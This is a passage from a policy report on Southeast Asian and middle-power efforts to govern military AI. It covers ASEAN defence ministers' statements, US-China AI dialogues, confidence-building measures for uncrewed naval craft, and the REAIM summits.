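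Several speakers wanted much more than the February statement contains.

| Speaker's institute | Main proposals on rules and institutions | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, armed forces research centre | A permanent ASEAN working group on AI in defence, and a code that limits some uses | Not specified |
| Indonesia, defence university | A regional code of conduct with operational limits | Yes |
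| Malaysia, institute of defence and security | Common guidelines first, regional AI policies later | The later policies |
| Brunei, defence ministry institute | A code of practice and a joint research consortium | Not specified |
| Philippines, national defence college | Guidelines on responsible use | No |

The Brunei speaker credited the ministers' statement with stressing transparency and keeping a human "in the loop", though neither expression is in it. The speaker still thought the statement lacked comprehensive safeguards. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar observed that ASEAN had no joint military AI programme. He thought consensus and non-interference preserved trust among members but could slow down any robust strategy on AI.

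The proposals for binding limits committed no defence ministry to anything, and many of the others made at Pattaya were for using more AI in disaster relief, border surveillance and joint exercises. But the proposals for limits came from institutes tied to the defence establishments of Indonesia and Malaysia, which shows that activists and European diplomats are not the only ones bringing the idea to the region.

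### Kuala Lumpur, October and November 2025

The ministers' next full meeting was in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* reports that Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said beforehand that ministers would adopt a joint statement on AI as one of 25 initiatives, a record for a single year. They did not adopt a new statement, and in their Kuala Lumpur declaration they only "welcome" the one they had adopted in February (ASEAN, 2025).

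The declaration includes none of the rules or bodies proposed at Pattaya. The ministers did adopt papers on search and rescue, the defence industry, undersea infrastructure and cooperation between military history institutes. The closest they came to following up was a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, one of the bodies through which they had said in February that they would cooperate on AI. But they described the roadmap's purpose as stronger cyber defence and did not mention AI. ASEAN (2025) issued a second statement that day, on the region's long-term security plans, which refers to "leveraging technology" without giving details.

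The partners joined on 1 November. Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, were both in Kuala Lumpur, so this was a good opportunity to get the great powers to accept some of the February wording. The joint statement of the ADMM-Plus (2025) does not mention AI. In it, the governments praise the seven working groups, promise to share information, and call for contributions that are "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding and resource-efficient". Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, asked the meeting to develop new norms for "emerging domains", but his examples were cybersecurity and network infrastructure, according to MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus Charts Way Forward at the 15th Anniversary*.

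It is not clear why AI was left out. A single objection would have been enough to remove it, but perhaps nobody proposed it, since the statement was mainly meant to mark the forum's fifteenth anniversary. In that case, ASEAN has not made a request on military AI that the great powers could have refused.

### The ASEAN Regional Forum

Foreign ministers meet separately in the ASEAN Regional Forum, which also includes both great powers and has done even less on military AI. The 37-paragraph chair's statement from its meeting in Manila on 23 July 2026 mentions AI once, as part of a changing environment for the security of information and communications technology, which means cyber security rather than targeting or weapons (ASEAN, 2026).

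The forum held eighteen meetings and activities in the preceding year, none of which had AI in its title.

A government that wanted to raise military AI at the forum would take a proposal to the relevant specialist meeting and the group on confidence-building, and then to senior officials for endorsement. The specialist meeting on cyber security is the obvious place to start. It already has a study group on preventing conflict arising from the use of information technology, and Indonesia, Canada and India will co-chair it until 2029. The forum adopted a ten-year plan of action in Manila and told its specialist meetings to update their work to match, so this is a better time than most to propose a new topic.

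It would still be slow. In the same statement, the ministers asked the co-chairs of past meetings to hand in their overdue summary reports by December.

### Cebu, October 2026

The defence department of the Philippines, the incoming chair, named AI as one of its key areas for 2026, along with maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). By June 2026 officials had drafts of a joint declaration and a statement ready for review.

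The ASEAN ministers met in Cebu on 28 October and the ADMM-Plus on 29 October. *Stronger regional unity essential* (Angeles, 2026) reported that the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, opened with a call for ASEAN unity and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Singapore's defence ministry said afterwards that ministers at the ADMM-Plus had discussed "the current geopolitical context" and practical cooperation. AI does not come up in the ministry's summary, as relayed in AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026).

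Attendance got more attention than any text. China sent only the defence attaché from its embassy in Manila. Guo and Liu's *China sends defense attaché to ADMM-Plus; Philippines to blame for participation downgrade* (2026) called this the lowest level of Chinese representation since the forum began in 2010. Guo and Liu write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but according to Entre Líneas' *Inaugura ASEAN en Filipinas cumbre de defensa con sus ocho países socios* (2026), the German broadcaster DW also described China's representative as low-profile.

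China and the Philippines disagree about why. China's defence ministry accused Philippine politicians of obstructing it and said that most ASEAN members had objected. Teodoro replied that this was "China's position, it is not ASEAN's position", and that no member had complained to him. The Philippines says that it did invite China. Global Times' *How the Philippines put up barriers to China's participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Manila sent the invitation less than a week before the meeting.

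The same article reports that nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia, did not send their defence ministers. Hegseth, who was in Cebu the day before, also skipped the ADMM-Plus, according to the article. If so, neither great power's defence minister attended. The paper has an obvious interest in making a Philippine meeting look like a failure, and it attributes the count of nine to unnamed participants.

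This is a weakness of a rotating chair. Each member gets a turn at setting the agenda, but a great power that has quarrelled with that year's host can punish the whole forum for it. Manila's confrontations with China at sea made Cebu a poor place to discuss military AI, even though the two issues are not directly connected.

### The American proposal

On 28 October Hegseth proposed a new framework for defence cooperation between the United States and ASEAN as a group, Angeles (2026) reported in *U.S. pursues new defense cooperation framework*. CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026) reported that he wanted better maritime awareness (knowing which ships and aircraft are where) and closer coordination between navies. Washington has not given details, but the framework is due to take shape in 2027, fifty years after ASEAN and the United States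 began formal relations.

Members' replies ranged from warm to silent, as Cepeda (2026), in *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, found:

- **The Philippines.** Teodoro told the meeting that a "robust US presence" was necessary for peace in the region.
- **Malaysia.** Khaled looked forward to the framework but said that Malaysia's approach had "never been about choosing sides".
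- **Thailand.** A foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the idea, provided that it complemented ASEAN's own meetings and did not worsen strategic competition.
- **Indonesia.** It had not replied in public by 2 November. Its deputy defence minister spoke in Cebu about ASEAN unity and centrality.

Singapore chairs the defence ministers' meetings in 2027, so it now has to turn the proposal into something all eleven members can accept. Its defence ministry told Cepeda that it "looks forward to facilitating" the proposal. The ministry was also careful to list ASEAN's exercises with China, India and Russia, and to present the framework as one arrangement among several.

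Gregory Poling of CSIS expects the framework to "knit together" existing American training, arms sales and capacity-building. Aries Arugay of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore thinks it could do more, as something concrete that binds the United States to the region. Analysts Cepeda interviewed did not expect a collective defence pact.

Nobody has publicly linked the framework to AI, but it could come to involve AI through maritime awareness. Armed forces, including the PLA, want to use AI to track thousands of vessels and pick out the unusual ones. If the United States shares software and data with Southeast Asian navies, some members will acquire American military AI without having decided to. Beijing might then treat their sensors as part of the American network.

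The proposal also gives ASEAN an unusual chance to bargain, because the United States is asking it for something. Members could make their agreement depend on modest terms, such as advance notice from the United States when autonomous systems will take part in joint exercises. The largest obstacle is probably that the members who most want the framework are the least likely to risk losing it by attaching conditions.

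### Whether being useful leads to influence

Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, gives a reason to value modest cooperation like that agreed by ministers in Penang. Muhammad Faizal (2025) argues in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* that an organisation like ASEAN has to be useful to stay relevant, and that relevance gives its members a practical reason to stay united while great-power competition pulls them apart. Unity lets them speak with one voice, which he considers the key to setting agendas and convening meetings. ASEAN has that power in place of a military alliance.

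He suggests that ASEAN militaries could use language models to write harder scenarios for crisis exercises, drones for search and rescue, and a shared platform for reporting damage to undersea cables. He also suggests a chatbot for the ADMM's website. Writing later in *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal (2025) goes further and proposes a maritime exercise that uses AI to predict what ships intend to do. The exercise could teach officers about AI's errors as well as its benefits, and the lessons could lead to measures such as advance notice of drone flights near maritime borders or a regional minimum for human oversight. He also wants defence officials to talk to the civilian officials who write ASEAN's rules on AI.

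The obvious objection is that ASEAN can host meetings and set the agenda without influencing what the participants do. Muhammad Faizal's argument answers this objection only if every step holds.

No great power would oppose most of the useful things he lists at the first step. Washington and Beijing can both support better disaster relief without losing ground in their competition with each other. This may make ASEAN more relevant to disaster relief without making it more relevant to military AI.

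The evidence for the second step, that relevance leads to unity, is mixed. In Kuala Lumpur, the ministers welcomed an ASEAN team to observe the ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand, a practical service to two members that had just been at war, but fighting resumed that December. If the Global Times count is right, Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia each sent a representative ranked below defence minister to the ADMM-Plus in Cebu, even though the forum's working groups are as useful to them as ever. Unity may also lead to relevance, since ASEAN decides by consensus and needs some unity before it can do anything useful.

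The weakest part of the argument is its last step, that unity gives ASEAN influence. Every member supported the February 2025 statement, but nothing in it would change an American or Chinese programme. Members could unite behind it partly because its demands were so modest. A firmer text might have influenced the great powers more, but members might not have adopted it.

Some evidence also supports Muhammad Faizal's view. Both great powers want ASEAN's goodwill and have taken trouble to win it. China's defence ministry described even the attaché it sent to Cebu as proof of its "firm support for ASEAN centrality", and Hegseth made an offer to the whole group when he could have dealt only with allies. At the 2025 meetings, Khaled called the United States "a proponent of security" and China "a critical promoter of global prosperity", according to Malay Mail (2025), and ASEAN held or planned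 naval exercises with both. Hegseth and Dong also met in Kuala Lumpur.

Muhammad Faizal claims only that cooperation on AI would show "some agency" in a field shaped by an arms race between stronger states. That claim is reasonable. Hosting defence meetings gives ASEAN access and some goodwill, but so far its members have not used either to ask for anything on military AI.

### How the route does on the four tests

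ASEAN's meetings only partly pass the test of attendance, and their record got worse in 2026. Both great powers have usually sent senior officials to the ADMM-Plus, and both belong to the Regional Forum, but they come to discuss regional security in general. No ASEAN-led ministerial meeting has brought them together specifically to discuss military AI.

Judging by the texts published since 2025, this route has not won the partners' endorsement. The partners did not sign the February statement or repeat any of it in November. The Regional Forum's single reference to AI in July 2026 is too vague, and too far from military use, to count as endorsement.

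No change in American or Chinese declared policy can be traced to these meetings, which is unsurprising, since ASEAN requested none. The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions resembles the line about human judgement in the February statement. This is weak evidence of ASEAN's influence, because governments and campaigners had been saying similar things for a decade. Neither power has made any commitment to ASEAN on AI, including on what it builds or how it operates.

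Singapore could test without much effort whether ASEAN's defence meetings can do more on military AI. The ADMM-Plus working groups finish their current cycle in 2027, and ministers have already adopted a guide to setting priorities among them, which Singapore and Brunei co-sponsored. Singapore could propose a group on AI, or formally add AI to the cyber security group's work. It could also put the sentence about accountability and machines into the draft of next year's ADMM-Plus statement. Washington and Beijing would both find it hard to explain an objection, given what Trump and Xi are said to have agreed.

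## Confidence-building measures for military AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) lowers the risk of accident or misreading without limiting anyone's weapons. Common examples are notifications, hotlines and codes of conduct. Governments developed most of them during the Cold War, when neither side would disarm but both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Researchers have since proposed versions for military AI, and the United States and China have begun to adopt a few. Other states did a lot to bring about some of the older measures but have so far had little involvement in the new ones.

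### How a CBM lowers risk

Suppose a navy plans to test thirty armed drone boats near a disputed reef. A rival watching on radar could mistake the test for the start of an attack. If the navy tells the rival's headquarters the date, place and number of boats a week ahead, officers there can compare what they see with the notice. The notice could be a lie, but extra boats or boats outside the stated area would then stand out. Such notice prevents officers from mistaking a drill for an attack, but does little to prevent other mistakes.

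*The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as arrangements for sharing information and increasing transparency. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on uncrewed craft from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a wider definition that also includes observers and inspections, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on forces' activities and readiness to fight.

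The same report distinguishes two ways a war can start or grow without anyone intending it. Accidental escalation begins with an accident or a false alarm. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns convinced American commanders that torpedo boats were attacking, and the United States went to war with North Vietnam. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but misjudges the response, as Germany did when it marched through Belgium in 1914 without expecting Britain to fight. Hotlines and signals mostly help with accidental escalation, while published doctrine helps more with inadvertent escalation because it shows a rival what is likely to provoke a response. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, draws similar distinctions.

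AI makes both kinds of mistake more likely. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) puts it. An autonomous boat does what its designers prepared it to do, even when that no longer makes sense. AI models have become much better at interpreting broad instructions since 2021, but when an uncrewed boat swerves towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain still has to guess whether an admiral ordered it, an operator made a mistake or the software failed.

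Confidence-building measures cannot stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and CNAS doubts that any agreement would have prevented this. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes on their border in 2020 despite several agreements to keep it calm. Those agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs as a result of the restrictions on weapons near the border.

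### Doctrine, testing and exercises

The simplest proposal is for governments to publish their rules on when a machine may act and when a person must decide, and to explain how their lawyers review new weapons. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would break international law. China is a member, and the United States reviews its weapons even though it is not. Publishing these rules and procedures gives away few secrets and can correct exaggerated fears. A government that thinks its rival's drones may fire without human approval has a reason to let its own do the same. ASEAN could easily host this exchange, because the ASEAN Regional Forum already collects yearly statements of security policy from its members and could ask each to add a page on AI.

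Sharing testing practices addresses a different worry, that each side may cut its tests short because it believes the other is doing so. CNAS called this a "race to the bottom" on safety in its 2021 paper. Testers could tell their counterparts how they look for failures without saying how well a weapon performs. That would avoid the problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing a rival's capability can encourage corner-cutting. But the exchange would reassure the other side only if there were careful testing to describe, and Hegseth's January strategy lets a Pentagon board waive testing rules. The ADMM-Plus working groups could run workshops on general methods, but neither great power is likely to discuss its newest systems in front of seventeen other governments.

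A navy or air force holding an exercise with autonomous craft would notify its neighbours and rivals of the area, the dates, the number and type of craft, and whether they were armed. This measure suits Southeast Asia particularly well because many of these exercises take place there. A country that hosts American or Chinese forces could make notice a condition of hosting them and publish it itself, without waiting for nineteen governments to agree.

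### Rules for uncrewed craft

Marking uncrewed craft would let anyone nearby know that nobody is aboard. Navies could use agreed lights, paint, radio calls or the position signals that merchant ships already broadcast. CNAS also wants a way to show that an operator has lost control of a craft, so that other captains don't mistake a malfunction for an attack.

Signalling that a boat is uncrewed or steered by software has drawbacks. A navy that knows a boat is empty may feel freer to ram it, and a navy that knows software is steering may provoke the boat to learn how it reacts, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". ASEAN's members could agree on markings for their own vessels, but a signal is useful only if every sailor recognises it. The natural places to set one are therefore two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

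An incidents agreement would combine several such rules. CNAS proposed one for autonomous systems in 2021, modelled on a US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes up the idea. In 2024 CNAS set out a sequence:

1. The United States declares rules for its own uncrewed craft, in coordination with friendly states. The suggested partners include Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore.
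2. Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing safety agreements.
3. They negotiate a fuller set of rules. Crewed ships would get radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed ones, neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors, and no uncrewed craft would carry nuclear weapons.

Either side could suspend all of these rules at any time, except the nuclear one. That makes the agreement easier to sign but weaker in a crisis, when the rules would matter most. CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise and concedes that governments might set them aside under pressure. Shooting down a drone lets a government show resolve without killing anyone, and some governments will want to remain free to do that.

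A regional forum could write most of these rules. CNAS recommends working them out among many navies and then adapting them for the two great powers, as happened with the code for naval encounters adopted in 2014.

### Hotlines and nuclear launch

A hotline lets one side explain an incident to someone on the other side who has the authority to hold fire. For AI, the useful message is often that a craft is out of control and nobody ordered what it did. That message has to arrive quickly, because in missile warfare the fleet that strikes effectively first usually wins, so a commander who suspects an attack has little reason to wait. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and CNAS found that China treats military links as a reward for better American behaviour, and so tends to cut them when relations are worst.

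ASEAN's defence ministries have a direct communications link, which could carry reports of incidents among members. It cannot replace a link between Washington and Beijing, although a member could pass on a message between the two if their link failed.

To commit to human control of nuclear launch, each nuclear power promises the others that a machine will never decide to launch, so that none has to fear an automatic response to a false alarm. ASEAN could call for such a promise but could not meaningfully make one itself, because none of its members has nuclear weapons.

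### Two uncrewed vessels in the South China Sea

In a hypothetical encounter, an uncrewed American vessel is heading west at night, twenty nautical miles from a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. An uncrewed Chinese vessel heading north will cross its path.

Suppose an American and a Chinese autonomous vessel are on crossing courses, with the American vessel on the Chinese one's right. Under the international collision regulations, the Chinese vessel must keep out of the way and the American vessel must hold its course and speed. Any competent navigation software can follow that rule, but the Chinese vessel has orders to shadow the American one closely and does not give way. Just before impact the American vessel turns away, the Chinese vessel turns to follow, and they collide, although each program has done roughly what its designers intended. Miguel Alberto Gomez, writing in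 the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025), warns of this kind of unpredictable behaviour when autonomous systems meet. Indonesia and the Philippines have both shown interest in buying autonomous weapons, so the risk extends beyond the great powers.

| Question | What existing rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives way? | The vessel with the other on its right | Whether cameras and software count as the "look-out by sight and hearing" that the regulations require |
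| What should both avoid? | Aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other, under the 2014 naval code | How a rule written for captains applies to software |
| Who answers the radio? | The code gives frequencies and standard signals | Whether an uncrewed vessel needs an operator within reach |
| How does a vessel show that it cannot steer? | Two red lights, one above the other | How it shows that its weapons or software are out of control |
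| May the other navy take the wreck? | Warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service are immune from seizure | Whether a vessel without a crew is a warship, which by legal definition has one |

In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the drone's mother ship was nearby. China said it had wanted to make sure an unidentified object was not a danger to shipping, and it returned the drone five days later. Nobody fired, but the drone was an unarmed research device, and an armed vessel carrying secret software would be harder to hand back.

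The two governments would also disagree about where the collision happened, and no rule of navigation can settle that disagreement. The United States would say it happened in international waters. China might say that an American vessel had entered Chinese waters, and treat the shadowing as lawful policing.

The International Maritime Organization now plans to have mandatory rules for autonomous ships in force by 2032, four years later than it planned in early 2024, and it is writing them for cargo ships. A short agreement among navies could fill the more urgent gaps sooner. Under it, each uncrewed vessel would have an operator whom others could reach by radio, a signal to show that control had been lost, and an owner with a right to recover it.

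### Whether AI can be inspected

Critics of agreements on military AI point out that inspectors cannot check software by counting it, as they do with missiles. A navy could change a remotely controlled drone's software overnight so that it chooses its own targets. Inspecting the code would reveal secrets that no armed force wants to share, and inspectors could not be sure that the drone would run the same code the next day.

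The usual reply is that most CBMs need no inspection. Nobody has to read a drone's code to see whether it showed the right lights, kept its distance or stayed inside the area named in a notice. CNAS sorts the possible subjects of an agreement by whether other navies can check them:

| Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Whether some craft are armed, and with what | Whether a person or software is in control |
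| Position, speed and altitude | What the craft will do if another approaches or attacks it |
| Day-to-day conduct near other vessels | Whether a navy or a contractor operates it |
| Lights and markings | How many craft are in the area |
| Radio warnings and broadcast positions | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |

The reply is convincing for encounters at sea and in the air. It is much less convincing for human control, the subject diplomats have discussed most, because a promise of human control depends on the first item in the right-hand column. Such a promise may still change how a government trains its officers and what it orders from suppliers, but a rival has to take it largely on trust.

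China is wary of verification. According to CNAS, some Chinese experts think the United States used arms inspections to pry open Soviet society, and Chinese officials tend to think trust must come before inspection, whereas Western officials hope inspection will create it. China also prefers verification by many states to inspection by one rival, so middle powers could have a role.

### What earlier agreements achieved

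The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the model for most proposals for military AI. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows, and aircraft buzzed ships. The agreement barred simulated attacks and required ships to stay well clear of each other and both sides to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, such as missile tests. Officers passed complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them, usually out of public view. The negotiators left out submerged submarines, which both navies most wanted to hide.

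CNAS concludes that the agreement reduced both the number and the severity of collisions and near-collisions. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, so the agreement was not the only cause, but the yearly meetings continued after relations worsened again. Its limits showed in February 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were deliberately sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage. The agreement applied to the high seas and did not settle who was entitled to sail where, a problem that exists on a larger scale in the South China Sea.

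No third state helped to write the 1972 agreement, though Britain, Canada and others later signed similar ones with Moscow. Third states mattered much more in Stockholm, where 35 countries, some of them outside both blocs, negotiated from 1984 to 1986. The resulting document required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to the larger ones. A state that suspected a violation could send inspectors, and the other state had no right to refuse.

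Nine neutral and non-aligned countries, including Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, made their own proposals at Stockholm. Their diplomats coordinated much of the drafting, which let each bloc accept wording that it would have rejected from the other. But they could not make the decisive concession, which came from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1986, when his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, travelled to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil. The neutrals had a draft ready when the Soviet position changed, and without one the chance for an agreement might have passed.

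The measures worked while governments wanted them to. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which the Soviet Union probably would not have allowed a few years earlier. In February 2022 Ukraine used a successor agreement to ask Russia to explain the troops massing on the Ukrainian border. Russia's failure to answer was a warning, but the agreement did not prevent the invasion.

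Smaller powers helped to start the two main codes for military encounters in Asia. Australia's navy promoted an early version of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea more than a decade before 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted it in Qingdao in 2014. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted guidelines for encounters between military aircraft in Singapore in October 2018. The ADMM-Plus, with both great powers present, backed both codes the next day. Both are voluntary, and the naval code does not cover coast guards, which are involved in many of the worst confrontations.

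The record since then is poor. A Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a reef in the South China Sea in September 2018, and another Chinese warship cut in front of an American one in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal.

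The codes may still be useful despite these numbers, since nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. But pilots and captains who know the code and come close anyway are probably following orders, and better signals would not stop them. American officials also reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The codes had not changed, so a decision in Beijing is the more likely cause.

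### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

At that 2023 meeting, according to Lawfare, the two presidents agreed to reopen talks between their armed forces and begin an official dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had committed to this two years earlier, so the main change was in China's position.

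The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still sort the radar and satellite data that reach a president, and a president who acted on its false alarm would technically be in control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore suggests seeking agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems too.

Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 mainly produced a trade truce. That same week, after meeting Dong Jun in Kuala Lumpur, Hegseth said they had agreed to set up military channels to keep problems from escalating. AI returned to the agenda in Beijing in May 2026, when the United States and China agreed to discuss AI safety protocols, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

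The summit in Washington that September produced more. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the system in Manhattan a few days beforehand and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing accepted within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and says the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

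The agreement left much unclear. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) observed that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". Analysts still thought the new working groups were worthwhile because they could stop disputes from growing, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

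The most awkward gap for military AI is between the AI channel and the planned military memorandum. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent, who runs the American side of the AI talks, described sharing ways to test advanced models before release, which sounds like a matter for civilian laboratories. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also promised exchanges on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". If two uncrewed warships collided, it is unclear whether the treasury officials or the admirals would handle it.

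Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions goes further than China's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the article does not mention weapons, armed forces or the military memorandum. Xi may have accepted more in private, and a vague public statement leaves him free to do so. Until Beijing confirms the military part, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The two presidents could clarify this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne reports they are due to meet again.

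### What third states contributed

Other countries contributed most clearly to these talks by hosting them. Switzerland hosted the AI meeting of May 2024, Peru hosted the summit where Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, and Malaysia hosted the defence meetings where Hegseth met Dong. Hosting has some value because leaders already attending a summit can meet without either appearing to ask for it. But there is no public evidence that a third government proposed or helped draft the nuclear statement, the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding.

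Washington has also insisted on keeping others out. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States had asked the G20 to leave AI ungoverned.

In unofficial dialogues, former officials, retired officers and academics can quietly try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since 2019, and the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue has also brought American and Chinese specialists together on military AI. These groups were discussing limits on military AI years before the two countries' presidents did, and some participants advise their governments,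 so the dialogues may well have helped prepare for the presidents' discussions. Because the dialogues are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

The field of confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI is small enough for modest sums to matter. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. After the project's one-day workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on CBMs for uncrewed systems that day than ever before in total. A middle power's foreign ministry could pay for years of such work with a small part of its budget.

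ASEAN could also adopt its own code of conduct for military AI, as an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes. The code would include confidence-building measures, keep to "clear, non-controversial guidelines" and ban high-risk uses. These last two aims conflict, because banning a weapon would be controversial with any member that wanted to buy it. Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft would be easier to agree on, since every navy in the region has an interest in avoiding collisions.

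On the four tests, confidence-building measures have done better than ASEAN's statements on AI. The great powers attended the forums that produced the naval and air codes, and endorsed both texts, which smaller states had helped to start. China's declared policy on nuclear launch also changed, but probably through direct talks. The codes have done worst on the test of operations, as the intercepts show. Neither power has yet accepted a multilateral code written for autonomous craft.

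Australia or ASEAN could therefore reasonably ask next for the existing codes to cover such craft. Southeast Asian states could also help check whether ships follow the codes. Singapore's navy runs an Information Fusion Centre where officers from many countries share reports on shipping, mostly about piracy, smuggling and accidents. With its members' agreement, the centre could also record dangerous encounters with uncrewed vessels, including where each vessel was and what signals it showed. Both great powers might dislike this, but if two uncrewed vessels collided, the centre's record might be the only one either side had reason to believe, because a third country kept it.

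## Military AI summits and UN resolutions led by middle powers

Rules for close encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft would cover only a small part of military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea have sought agreement on broader principles for every military use of AI, from choosing targets to advising commanders. They began the REAIM summits in 2023 and took the summits' ideas to the UN General Assembly a year later. None of the resulting texts is legally binding. Support at the UN has grown to 171 states, but the United States now opposes the effort it once backed, and China has not endorsed a summit text since the first.

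### How a non-binding norm works

A norm here is a shared expectation about how governments should behave. Diplomats first agree on wording, such as a promise that a human will stay responsible for any use of force. Governments that endorse the wording then turn it into national policy through orders to the armed forces, legal reviews and contracts with suppliers. If a government later breaks the norm, allies complain, members of parliament ask questions, and other governments trust its next promise less.

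A norm can affect which weapons a country buys without a treaty. For example, a country might endorse a text under which commanders must be able to see why a targeting system recommended a strike. If its defence ministry makes this a condition in the next tender, a supplier whose system doesn't provide this information loses the contract. The norm may also outlast the minister who agreed to it, because removing a rule from contracts and training manuals takes effort.

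Reputation is the weakest part of this mechanism. A state's reputation suffers only if others can see that it broke a commitment, and outsiders rarely learn how an army chose a target. The commitment must also be worded clearly enough to establish a breach, and "responsible use" is too vague for that. In the game-theory terms used earlier, reputational damage is therefore only a small penalty for racing.

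In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink estimated that a norm seldom spreads quickly until about a third of all states have adopted it. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For military AI, the United States and China are the obvious examples.

### From The Hague to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states, including both great powers, endorsed its Call to Action, in which governments invited one another to write national strategies for responsible military AI. The Netherlands also set up an expert panel, the Global Commission on REAIM, to work out what responsible use should mean in practice.

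South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with Singapore among the co-hosts. More than 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Blueprint for Action. Within weeks, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee, which votes on disarmament and security texts before the full General Assembly does.

A summit can include companies and researchers, and can adopt whatever the willing states accept. But the hosts choose the guests, and they did not invite Russia to The Hague. At the UN every member has a vote, so supporters of a text that passes can claim it represents most of the world. Some observers think the UN process has drawn support away from the summits. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) rejects this, pointing out that the same two governments lead both.

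South Korea also used its temporary seat on the Security Council to convene a debate on AI in September 2025. Its delegate later told the First Committee that about 80 states and observers took part (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

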